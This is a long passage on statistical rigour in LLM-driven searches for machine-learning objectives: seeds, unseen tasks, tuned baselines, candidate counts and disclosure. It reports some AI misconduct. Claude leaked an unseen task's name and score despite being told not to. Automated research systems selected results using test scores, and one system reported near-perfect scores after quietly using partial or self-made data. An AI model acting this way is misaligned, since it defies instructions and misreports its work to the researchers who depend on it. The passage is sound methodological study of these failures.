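The first three programs learned something useful beyond their own task. The Walker2d program changed its behaviour at fixed step counts, and its score on quadruped-walk was 0.669 below the baseline's 0.932. Testing on new Walker2d seeds would not have revealed this poor transfer. The researchers later replaced that program with a better one for Walker2d, so the published winner may not transfer as poorly.

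The choice of baseline makes the transfer look stronger. The paper reports scores for open-source implementations elsewhere, and the Humanoid program beats them on only three of the eight other tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, it scores 0.481, compared with 0.73 for the open-source program.

Anyone who now picks the Humanoid program because it transferred best of the four would need other tasks to measure how well it transfers.

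Starting the search from stronger code also reduced the gains. The median SAC improvement was 39.8% across 17 tasks when the search began with the researchers' own code, but 2.6% across nine tasks when it began with open-source code. On those nine tasks, the median improvement was 20.1% when the search began with the researchers' code, so the difference in tasks explains only part of the gap.

Six of the nine gains over the open-source code were smaller than the combined variation between seeds (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations). The clearest gain, on walker-run, was 2.2 times that variation, or about 3.1 standard errors. With only three seeds, that gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.025, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tasks.

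However, all nine gains were positive. If the measurements were unbiased and the programs were no better than their starting code, the chance of this would be only 1 in 512. The search probably did find small improvements on some of these tasks, but the selection seeds were reused, so the 1 in 512 figure overstates the evidence.

### Hiding the unseen tasks until the search ends

The rules are easier to follow if the software enforces them. *DiscoGen*, a task generator by Goldie, Wang and colleagues, does this for language-model agents that write machine learning algorithms. It covers 14 fields, including image classification and reinforcement learning. For each task, it sets which parts of a program the agent may rewrite, which datasets are used for selection and which are unseen.

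At first, DiscoGen creates only the files for the selection datasets. The agent can run experiments on these datasets but cannot see which datasets will come later. When the agent finishes, DiscoGen creates the files for the unseen datasets and overwrites everything except the code the agent was allowed to change. The agent therefore cannot tune on the unseen datasets during the search or carry over a modified scoring program.

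Some information about the unseen datasets can still leak into the search, either through the language model's training data or because those datasets closely resemble the ones used for selection. In one image-classification split, the agent develops its algorithm on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, and the unseen group includes a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion tasks, but this is not the number of independent tests. A field with *m* editable parts, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the surrounding code has

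6*b* × (2^*m* − 1) × (3^*d* − 2^(*d* + 1) + 1)

tasks. The 6 covers two kinds of starting code and three measures of success. The last factor counts the ways to mark each dataset as selection, unseen or excluded, with at least one in each of the first two groups. Image classification has four parts and nine datasets, which gives 1,679,400 tasks. A loss that suits those nine datasets could do well on all the combinations and still fail on a tenth.

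### What DiscoBench found

DiscoBench is a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents. Goldie and colleagues ran agents based on three language models, usually three times per task, and rated the resulting algorithms with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead means about a 91% chance of winning a comparison. The baseline is the unmodified standard code.

Failed runs lower an agent's rating, so the researchers also repeated many of the simpler tasks until every model had three working solutions. The table gives both results from the paper's latest version.

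| Entrant | All runs: selection | All runs: unseen | Working solutions: selection | Working solutions: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1129 | 1144 | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 948 | 928 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 | 885 | 894 |

Across all runs, the baseline's lead over DeepSeek grew from 98 Elo points on the selection datasets to 146 on the unseen ones. Devstral2 also lost ground. GPT-OSS gained 39 points but remained well behind the baseline. Elo ratings are relative, so this gain does not mean that its algorithms scored higher in absolute terms on the unseen datasets.

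The pattern is clearer when only working solutions are compared. The baseline gained 73 points, and its 95% intervals for the two groups do not overlap. GPT-OSS gained only 9 points, so failed runs may explain much of its larger gain in the first comparison. Goldie and colleagues see signs that the agents overfitted the selection datasets. Some runs failed because their code assumed the exact data dimensions of those datasets, which is a crude form of overfitting.

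Overfitting may not explain the whole shift. The researchers reserved slow datasets for the unseen group, and standard algorithms may do relatively better on those. People may also have developed the baselines on some of the datasets the agents had not seen.

The project page from Goldie and colleagues still shows ratings from an earlier version, which differ from the ones here, so readers should check which version they are using.

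### Learning from one task or thirty

Goldie and colleagues also tested whether more varied tasks improve results on unseen data. In each of four searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for a DeepSeek agent 30 times, using scores from DiscoGen tasks. One search used a single task throughout, and the others moved through 5, 10 and 30 tasks. The researchers then tested the final instructions from each search on DiscoBench.

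| Tasks used to improve the instructions | Selection datasets, familiar fields | Unseen datasets, familiar fields | Unseen datasets, new fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

The ratings on unseen datasets rise with the number of tasks, while those on selection datasets go up and down. Someone who looked only at the selection datasets would have preferred the instructions from five tasks to those from 30.

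The 95% intervals for one task and 30 tasks are far apart in the familiar fields but overlap in the new ones. The intervals do not measure how much the result would change if Claude repeated the process, and the researchers present one final set of instructions for each number of tasks.

In the single-task search, Claude wrote the agent's instructions and could see scores on both groups of datasets. The researchers told it not to reveal the unseen datasets to the agent, but its final instructions name Asterix, one of the unseen games, and give a score for it. Hiding files from an agent does not prevent leaks if a model that has seen the results writes the agent's instructions.

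### How many seeds a confirmation needs

*How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explains how the number of seeds affects the risk of a wrong conclusion in reinforcement learning. The required number depends mostly on the size of the gain compared with the noise. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, using a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive. If δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the winner and the baseline each need about

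12.4 × (σ/δ)² + 0.7

runs, rounded up.

| True gain compared with the noise | Seeds for each program |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as large | 7 |
| equal | 14 |
| half as large | 51 |
| a quarter as large | 199 |

For the gain in this formula, a researcher can use a corrected estimate or the smallest gain that would make the new objective worth using, but should not use the winner's selection score minus the baseline. In the earlier score-correction example, the best of 100 candidates seemed to gain 0.125, but its expected true gain was only 0.045, with noise of 0.04. A researcher who planned for 0.125 would think three seeds were enough, but the chance of detecting a gain of 0.045 with three seeds is only about 31%. Reaching 80% takes 11 seeds for each program.

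The same formula shows which of RLDiscover's smaller gains are worth confirming. The noise in three runs suggests that confirming a gain as large as the one on Ant over open-source code would take about seven seeds per program, while one as large as the gain on HalfCheetah would take about 158. At roughly 1.9 GPU-hours per run, the HalfCheetah test would use seven times as much compute as a whole search to confirm an improvement of 0.6%.

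Colas and colleagues warn that the usual statistical tests can misstate the risk of error when their assumptions fail. Results on tasks such as pick-place, where runs either work or fail completely, fit a bell curve poorly, so it is better to count successes. If the winner's true success rate on pick-place is one in three and the baseline never succeeds, each needs 19 runs to give an 80% chance of showing a difference.

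### Dividing a fixed budget

Confirmation takes compute from the search, but often makes the search only slightly worse. The next table shows ways to divide 200 training runs between search and confirmation in the same example, where the average candidate is as good as the baseline. Each candidate gets one run in the search, and the winner and the baseline split the remaining runs equally.

| Candidates searched | New seeds for each program | Winner's expected true gain | Standard error of the confirmed gain | Chance of detecting that gain |
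|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.049 | no test | no test |
| 194 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 35% |
| 180 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 84% |
| 160 | 20 | 0.048 | 0.013 | 98% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.008 | over 99% |

Moving 40 runs from the search to the test lowers the expected gain by about 3%, because the last few dozen candidates improve the best result only slightly. The chances in the final column assume the winner's true gain equals its expected value. Some winners will gain less, so it is sensible to reserve more than the minimum number of runs for the test.

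A search that builds on earlier candidates may lose more when it stops early. The search log can help researchers decide whether to stop early, since it shows how much the last part of previous searches contributed. Full-length runs may also take far more compute than screening runs. In RLDiscover, testing a winner and its baseline on ten new seeds each would take about 39 GPU-hours, compared with 87 for the search. Metoyer used 340 of 1,900 training runs, or 18%, for the final tests.

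To support a claim about tasks in general, researchers should spend the reserved runs on more tasks before adding seeds. In the earlier small-suite example, the gain had a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks and 8 between seeds. If the true gain averages 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 42 tasks with one seed each, or 84 runs including the baseline. Using five seeds per task reduces the requirement to about 30 tasks but raises the total to 300 runs. Few suites have that many unseen tasks, so researchers can usually confirm a gain only on the tasks they tested.

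## Giving the baselines the same search

A discovered loss or reward may beat a baseline, even on new seeds and unseen tasks, because more effort went into finding it. It is the best of hundreds of candidates, and researchers often compare it with a standard algorithm at its default settings. Spending the same effort on tuning the standard algorithm would probably have improved it too.

### One trial against a hundred

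Suppose a standard algorithm scores 0.60 on average across reasonable settings. The true quality of those settings varies with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the earlier score-correction example. A search proposes 100 new objectives with the same average quality, spread and noise, so on average, a new objective is no better than a new setting of the standard algorithm.

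| What the researchers tried, one run each | Expected best score in the search | Expected score of that winner on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, 1 setting | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Standard algorithm, 10 settings | 0.677 | 0.628 |
| Standard algorithm, 25 settings | 0.698 | 0.635 |
| Standard algorithm, 100 settings | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| 100 discovered objectives | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The best discovered objective appears to gain 0.125 over the single baseline setting. Testing with new seeds removes 0.080 of that. The remaining 0.045 is real and would persist however many more tests were run, but it is not evidence for the new objective, because 100 trials of the old algorithm gain just as much.

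If the new objectives were truly better by 0.02 on average, the comparison with 100 settings would show a lead of 0.02 on new seeds, while the comparison with one setting would show 0.065, more than three times the true lead.

### Which comparison supports which claim

| Claim | Fair comparison | What both sides share |
|---|---|---|
| The new objective is better | The standard objective, tuned with as many trials | Selection tasks, training length, number of trials |
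| The search method is better | Independent samples from the same language model | Model, task description, scoring, budget |
| The gain is more than repair of weak code | The same search, started from a strong implementation | Search procedure and budget |

A paper needs only the comparison that matches its claim. If independent sampling finds an equally good loss, the evolved loss is still good, but the evolutionary search was unnecessary. A search method can also beat independent sampling without producing anything better than a tuned standard loss.

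When researchers tune the winning candidate's constants separately for each environment after the search, as Sygkounas and colleagues did, the standard algorithm should also get the same number of extra trials in each environment.

A search can make large gains by fixing ordinary weaknesses in its starting code, which is probably why RLDiscover's gains were much smaller when Li and colleagues started from open-source code. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) similarly traced a language model's apparent advantage in tuning models for tabular data to the good default configuration it started with. Classical tuning methods given the same default caught up with the language model within a few evaluations and then overtook it.

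*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), on control programs for mobile networks, combines two of these comparisons. Its seven configurations cover prompting alone, evolution from scratch and evolution from each of five existing programs. Each configuration had ten runs of 64 proposals, with the same model and scoring. Prompting alone gained little after the first few draws, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving. The 64 proposals do not include the work that went into the existing programs, so the final scores of the versions that started from them do not measure the search alone.

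### How far tuning moves a standard algorithm

In reinforcement learning, tuning alone can produce gains as large as those reported for new algorithms. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO on three Brax robots with budgets of 16 and 64 full training runs. They repeated the tuning three times and tested each chosen configuration on ten new seeds. One of their tuners, DEHB, tries many settings in short runs and trains only the promising ones for longer.

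| PPO settings | Ant | Halfcheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brax defaults | 3,448 | 6,904 | 3,235 |
| DEHB, 16 runs | 4,288 | 4,928 | 3,167 |
| DEHB, 64 runs | 4,696 | 8,039 | 5,205 |
| Random search, 64 runs | 669 | 950 | 325 |

With 64 runs, DEHB raised the average scores by 36%, 16% and 61%, although the Humanoid result varied widely. The smaller budget helped only on Ant. Random search did far worse than the defaults because it overfitted the tuning seeds. On Ant, the settings it chose averaged 6,344 on those seeds but 669 on new ones.

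A tuned baseline can therefore perform worse than an untuned one, which would make the new objective look better than it is. Researchers can guard against this by including the default settings among the trials and retesting the leading settings on fresh seeds before choosing among them. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the baseline and the proposed method the same tuning budget, and using separate seeds for tuning and testing.

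Giving the standard algorithm the same search is reasonable, even though its defaults already contain earlier people's tuning and may give it an advantage. Eimer and colleagues, for example, could not find out how Brax's developers had chosen their defaults. The new objective usually inherits many of the standard algorithm's settings too, and someone choosing between two algorithms today wants to know which is better after the same further effort.

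Newer evidence comes from offline learning, where agents learn from recorded data. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms across 114 datasets, with about 200 trials for most algorithm-dataset pairs. Tuning changed the order of the algorithms as well as their scores. On 49 shared datasets, for example, IQL overtook BCQ. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of these pairs, so running more seeds at one arbitrary setting does not reduce the larger source of uncertainty.

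Which algorithm is preferred can also depend on the size of the budget. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), the preference between two algorithms reversed once the budget reached eight evaluations.

Ordinary tuning can compete with rewriting the code. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) gave classical tuners and language-model agents the same compute to improve the training of a small language model. The classical tuners did better, and letting an agent edit the source code narrowed the gap but did not close it. The best result came from combining classical tuning with a language model. The agents used early-2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6, so current models might do better.

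### Simple sampling as a rival to evolution

Researchers who automate the design of neural networks ran into this problem years earlier. By 2019, they had elaborate methods for choosing a network's architecture, meaning its layers and connections. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tried random architectures and stopped unpromising training runs early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on both a language benchmark and CIFAR-10.

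Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran the equivalent test for language models that write programs. They used two baselines:

- **Independent sampling** sends the same prompt to the model many times, scores every program and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** generates a batch of 20 programs, then adds three that ran successfully, with their scores, to the prompt for each new program. It picks those three at random rather than favouring high scores. After ten batches it starts again.

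The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that maintains several populations of programs and selects parents by quality and diversity. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, enough for 500 to 800 ShinkaEvolve generations. The goal in each of the nine problems was to find a better mathematical bound, such as a larger sum of radii for 26 circles packed into a square.

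Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost. These results support the word "competitive" in the paper's title, but they don't show that simple sampling is better.

The baselines were also competitive in other domains. On ten programming problems that called for good heuristics, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight, with 50 programs each. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six, while independent sampling beat it in only two. None of these domains involved searching for losses or rewards, although Gideoni and colleagues describe Eureka's reward search as similar to their sequential baseline.

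Two parts of the setup mattered more than the choice of search method. One was the mathematical formulation of the problem. On one problem, where lower values are better, all three methods reached 0.3521, then improved to 0.3482 after the researchers rewrote the formulation to allow a larger class of functions. For a loss search, the closest equivalent is the set of inputs and operations that a candidate may use.

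The other was the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's usual circle-packing prompt contains expert hints, and the system found its best-known packing in three of three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain one. With so few runs, a split at least that favourable to the hints would occur one time in five if the prompt made no difference. Both baselines did worse with the expert prompt than with the plain one, so sharing it did not make the comparison neutral. Hints written for one system's typical mistakes may not suit another system.

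### When noisy scores choose the winner

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent scaffolds, programs that coordinate several calls to a language model to answer a question. They used the methods to choose scaffolds on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with three evaluations per question, then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 competition.

The scaffolds selected by independent sampling and by the evolutionary systems all lost more than 10% in accuracy between the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Majority voting, which asks the model each question five or ten times and keeps the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat all of them on the 2025 questions. The newer competition was probably harder, which would explain some of the fall. But when the researchers repeated the evaluations ten times, the scaffolds' scores fell on the original 2024 questions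 too, so the search had partly selected lucky results. ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from independent sampling also disappeared, and in a random pair of runs its scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

The researchers address this with an evaluation cascade, which tests every scaffold briefly and gives only the best 20% a longer test. With 50 scaffolds, running each through the questions three times and the best ten another ten times would take 250 passes, compared with 500 for running all 50 ten times. The researchers then choose the finalist most likely to score highest if each is run once, so a rare, very high score counts for less than it would in an average.

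With the cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all those chosen without it. The cascade clearly improved selection, but the best scaffold only roughly matched a ten-answer majority vote, a method anyone could write by hand. The researchers did not report a ShinkaEvolve search with the same cascade, so the result does not show which search method is better.

### What counts as the same budget

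Searches that make the same number of proposals can use very different numbers of tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged searches and found that an evolved proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. An evolutionary prompt includes the current program and some earlier ones, while an independent sample needs only the task description.

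One study compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, for 15 method-task pairs. At equal token cost, evolution's advantage was 5% or less on 12 pairs and 23% to 28% on the other three. Those three were all on the same geometry problem, where editing a good program kept improving the result.

Changing the unit from proposals to tokens lowered the average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Disqualifying programs that skipped most of their task made a bigger difference. On the scheduling problem, it reduced AdaEvolve's score from about five times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times. Independent sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison, but evolution had not, so a larger budget could favour evolution.

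Training with a candidate loss or reward often takes far more compute than writing its code. A candidate needs the same training run whether it was evolved or sampled independently, so GPU-hours or full training runs are usually the right unit for measuring the search budget.

Searches that try the same number of candidates can still produce very different results, depending on what they are allowed to change. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) compared a joint search over rewards and the information the agent observes with searches over only one of the two. Each search tried 30 candidates, and its winner was retrained on ten seeds. On the hardest grid-world task, the joint search's winner succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 1% for the reward-only search's winner. On a robot-arm task, the joint search's winner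 succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 0% for the observation-only search's winner.

Extra complexity in the search method seems to add less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published reward-search methods with equal amounts of agent training. REvolve was strongest on three of four groups of tasks, and the others were hard to tell apart. Of 30 individual design choices, only four clearly helped, including a summary of the training feedback and a longer history in the prompt. After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, the researchers added five simple choices to an existing method. That recipe and a close variant ranked first and second across 21 tasks, and still did when the development tasks were excluded.

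### When a matched comparison costs too much

Giving the baselines the same search takes a lot of compute. The staged evaluation in a typical RLDiscover search took 87 GPU-hours. Tuning the baseline through the same stages would add about 87 more, and an independent-sampling comparison would add about another 87. Few teams can triple the compute for every search, but several options use less and keep much of the benefit.

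A smaller tuning budget is often enough to reveal a weak baseline. Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement on continuous-control tasks came within 25 to 50 trials, and they recommend that range as a compromise. The ranking of the algorithms took more trials to stabilize, so a narrow win over a baseline tuned with 25 trials is weak evidence. In the worked example, the standard algorithm reaches 0.635 after a search of 25 settings, only 0.010 below its result with 100.

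Existing logs can supply comparisons at smaller budgets. Oved and colleagues calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of runs and iterations from searches they had already completed. For independent samples with little noise in their scores, the calculation is short. If *c* of *n* samples match the evolved winner, the chance that at least one of *k* samples would have done so is

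1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. If 5 of 200 match, a budget of 50 would have found a match about 77% of the time.

Many searches already contain a small independent-sampling experiment. Eureka ran five searches per task, and each began with 16 rewards that GPT-4 wrote before seeing any results, for a total of 80 proposals per task without feedback. Comparing the best of these with the best of 80 later proposals would give a rough idea of how much the feedback added.

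A curve of expected score against tuning budget is more useful than a single tuned result. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a curve for a new method on one maze task. The method's expected success rate was 65% after one evaluation, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200, while the best of three tuned baselines reached 53%. Because the new method was expected to beat the tuned baselines after a single evaluation, unequal tuning cannot explain its lead on that task.

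Teams can also run the full matched comparison on a few tasks, provided they choose those tasks before seeing where the new objective does well. If even that takes too much compute, they can claim only what they tested, such as an improvement over PPO at its default settings.

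## Publishing the count, and judging a paper that omits it

Readers can correct a winning score only if the researchers publish how they found it. The necessary facts fit on one page, and a team that kept a search log already has nearly all of them.

### A disclosure form

The form below describes a fictional search for a loss function to train simulated robots. A language model proposed the losses and received each one's average score before writing the next. Scores run from 0 to 100, and ± marks one standard error.

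| Line | Entry for the invented search | What a reader can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at each stage | 300 proposed; 240 distinct losses ran and had one short run per task; 12 had full-length training; 10 more settings tried for the best; 1 published | The candidate count, here 240 + 10 = 250 |
| Runs started and dropped | One search stopped after 60 proposals because scores were low (included above); one lost to a power cut before anyone saw a score (excluded) | Whether the count covers the whole project |
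| Choice of the winner | A program took the highest average on the selection tasks; nobody overruled it | Which scores need correcting |
| Seeds | Selection: 0 to 2. Confirmation: 100 to 109 | How much of the lead was luck in training |
| Earlier use of each task | Selection: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d; the learning rate came from a paper that tuned it on Ant. Unseen: eight robot-arm tasks with no known influence on the design | How many tasks really were unseen |
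| Lead over the tuned baseline, and correction | Selection: 6.0 ± 1.8, Bonferroni for 250. New seeds: 3.6. Unseen tasks: 2.4 ± 0.9, one planned test | Corrected p-values |
| Compute | Screening 48 GPU-hours; full-length training 72; tuning 60; confirmation 120 | Whether the counts are plausible |
| Search log | Public archive with code, scores and seeds | All of the above, independently |

The selection lead of 6.0 points is 3.3 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0004. Correcting for 250 candidates raises it to 0.11, and even this correction is too lenient because the language model learned from earlier scores. With new seeds the lead fell to 3.6 points, so about 2.4 points probably came from luck in training. On the eight unseen tasks the lead was 2.4 points, and its p-value of about 0.016 needs no correction. The team can claim a general improvement about 40% as large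 as the selection lead.

The compute line makes it harder to leave out a stage. Screening 240 losses on four tasks takes 960 short runs, which at three minutes each add up to the stated 48 GPU-hours. If the team had listed only its 12 finalists, those hours would be unexplained.

Li and colleagues nearly complete such a form for RLDiscover, giving the number of candidates and GPU-hours for each stage and the result for most individual seeds. But they withhold the language model's name during anonymous review, so readers cannot yet investigate which benchmark papers it might have learned from. Resuming the Walker2d search raised the winner's score from 0.760 to 0.905 on their adjusted scale, but they don't say how many more candidates this took.

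They ran 144 further searches to compare versions of their method, and could have published the best program from any of these. Without the detail they report, readers might suspect that they did. But on HalfCheetah, three such searches with the full method averaged 0.763, while the program they published from the same starting code scored 0.604, so they evidently did not pick the best of everything they had run.

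### The break-even count

A reader who has a p-value but no candidate count can turn the Bonferroni correction around. The *break-even count* is the number of candidates at which a result stops being significant:

break-even count = α / unadjusted p-value

At the usual accepted error rate (α) of 0.05, a p-value of 0.001 gives a break-even count of 50. If the search probably tried more than 50 candidates, its result probably fails the correction.

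Many papers print a standard error instead of a p-value. The next table converts a lead directly, provided the researchers measured the noise well.

| Lead over the baseline | One-sided p-value | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 0.023 | 2 |
| 3 standard errors | 0.0013 | 37 |
| 4 standard errors | 0.00003 | about 1,600 |
| 5 standard errors | 0.0000003 | about 174,000 |

With only three runs per program, a lead of four standard errors has a break-even count of about 6, because three runs give a poor estimate of how large the noise is.

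The break-even count has the same limits as the Bonferroni correction. A count below it does not rule out selection bias if the search used earlier scores to generate new candidates. If many candidates are near-copies of one another, a count slightly above it is weak grounds for rejecting a claim.

RLDiscover's result for PPO on the Hopper robot shows why the stage matters. The evolved program averaged 3,525.5 over three seeds, against 1,920.0 for its starting code, a lead of 7.7 standard errors. A t-test that assumes equal noise gives a p-value of 0.0008 and a break-even count of about 65. The result passes if the right count is the five finalists and fails if it is the roughly 230 candidates in a typical search. The smaller count is right only if the finalists were tested with new randomness after screening, which is unclear from the seeds. If the starting code is noisier than the winner,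 as the six runs suggest, the break-even count drops to about 7.

### Estimating a missing count

Readers can often work out a usable range for the candidate count from total compute. In RLDiscover, screening a candidate took about 0.16 GPU-hours and training one at full length took about 5.8. If Li and colleagues had published only those figures and the total of 87 GPU-hours per search, a reader could have calculated that the search tried at least 15 candidates, if it trained all of them fully, and at most about 540, if it only screened them. The actual number was about 230.

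That range is wide, but it settles some cases:

- A p-value above 0.0033 fails for every count from 15 to 540.
- A p-value below 0.00009 passes Bonferroni for every count in the range.
- Between the two, compute alone does not decide the matter.

A reader can also use run time to estimate the maximum number of candidates. If a search used eight GPUs for three days and one training run takes 20 minutes, there was time for 1,728 runs. With three seeds per candidate, the search tried at most 576 candidates, unless it stopped poor ones early or ran several on each GPU at once.

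Released code may contain the population size and the number of generations, whose product is the number of proposals in one search. The researchers may have changed these settings, so comparing the product with the reported run time is a useful check. If the released candidates have serial numbers, the highest number is a lower limit on how many the search proposed.

All these estimates can miss pilot runs and abandoned searches, since researchers often report compute only for the experiments in the paper. No conclusion is possible when a paper reports neither error estimates nor individual scores, because there is no p-value to start from, or when the break-even count falls inside the plausible range, as 200 does in a range of 15 to 540. In these cases the claim is unsupported, but it has not been shown to be wrong.

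### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) had to estimate from outside how many private model variants companies had tested. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on public votes, let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and published scores only for models that became public. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The real numbers could be higher, because the researchers sampled only part of the traffic.

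They also submitted the same model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error. If the printed margins of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants should score about 22 points too high on average.

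The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report conflicting gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main discussion. LMArena objects that the result depends on the spread of the simulated scores, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the reply, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

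LMArena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. This is compatible with the 22 points calculated above, since noise shrinks as votes accumulate. Neither side is neutral, because several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own rules.

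Both sides are partly right, because the gain from testing many variants is partly real and partly luck. A published count would let readers estimate the part due to luck. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, but readers can't tell from these totals how many variants any one company tested to choose its entry.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current rules still let companies test several variants and receive the results privately. If one of those models is later released, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive to confirm it. The rules do not require anyone to publish the number of variants.

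New votes remove the effect of luck, but they come from the same kind of voter, so they cannot show that a company chose a variant because it suited those voters. This was a concern with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. The operator then added the publicly released version for comparison.

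### How far logs expose hidden selection

Automated research systems can select results in ways that their users never notice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that run experiments, choose among them and write a paper about the result.

For each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

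| System | Chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores: original, then reversed | Chose the one with the worst: original, then reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, then 43.5% | 1.0%, then 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0%, then 31.5% | 0%, then 49.0% |

Both systems used test scores to decide which experiment to pursue or report. The test scores in their papers are therefore selection scores, even though a reader would take them for a final check.

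The papers left out other choices too. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

To test whether more disclosure helps, the researchers used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit 200 projects, half of which selected results after the fact. It classified 53.5% correctly from the paper alone, little better than guessing, and 70.0% when it also had the logs and code. The share of after-the-fact selection it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while the false alarm rate barely changed, from 25% to 27%. Across all four problems in the study, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%.

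The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for each of the four improvements, but recalculating from the printed accuracies gives about 0.001 for hidden selection. That is still good evidence that logs help.

An auditor this accurate can help choose which papers to examine, but it should not decide whether a paper hid its selection. If one paper in five did, only about 38% of the papers the auditor flagged would have done so. The model dates from May 2025, so newer ones may do better. However, no auditor can find candidates that were never logged, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss deliberate concealment.

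### What existing checklists ask for

The closest existing form is *The NAS Best Practices Checklist* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2021), written for neural architecture search, where programs look for better network designs. Lindauer and Hutter ask whether researchers released the code and settings for the search, reported seeds, compared it with random search, and stated the time for the whole method and the resources used for tuning. They do not ask how many designs the search tried. A reader could often work out the number from the other answers, but only for the searches the researchers chose to describe.

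Conference forms collect some of the same information. The form used by NeurIPS (2022), a leading machine learning conference, had four questions about experiments, on code and data, training details and hyperparameter selection, error bars, and total compute. None covered the candidate count, although the compute answer can help a reader estimate it.

The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language processing conference, has an item for the validation score behind each test result. If the winner was chosen on validation data, the gap between the two scores roughly indicates how much selection inflated the validation score. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several such conferences, bases part of its checklist on one that grew out of *Show Your Work*, a 2019 paper by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. Checklists in this tradition have also included the number of training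 and evaluation runs in a hyperparameter search. That number is close to a candidate count, but it can leave out changed prompts, dropped searches and winners picked by hand.

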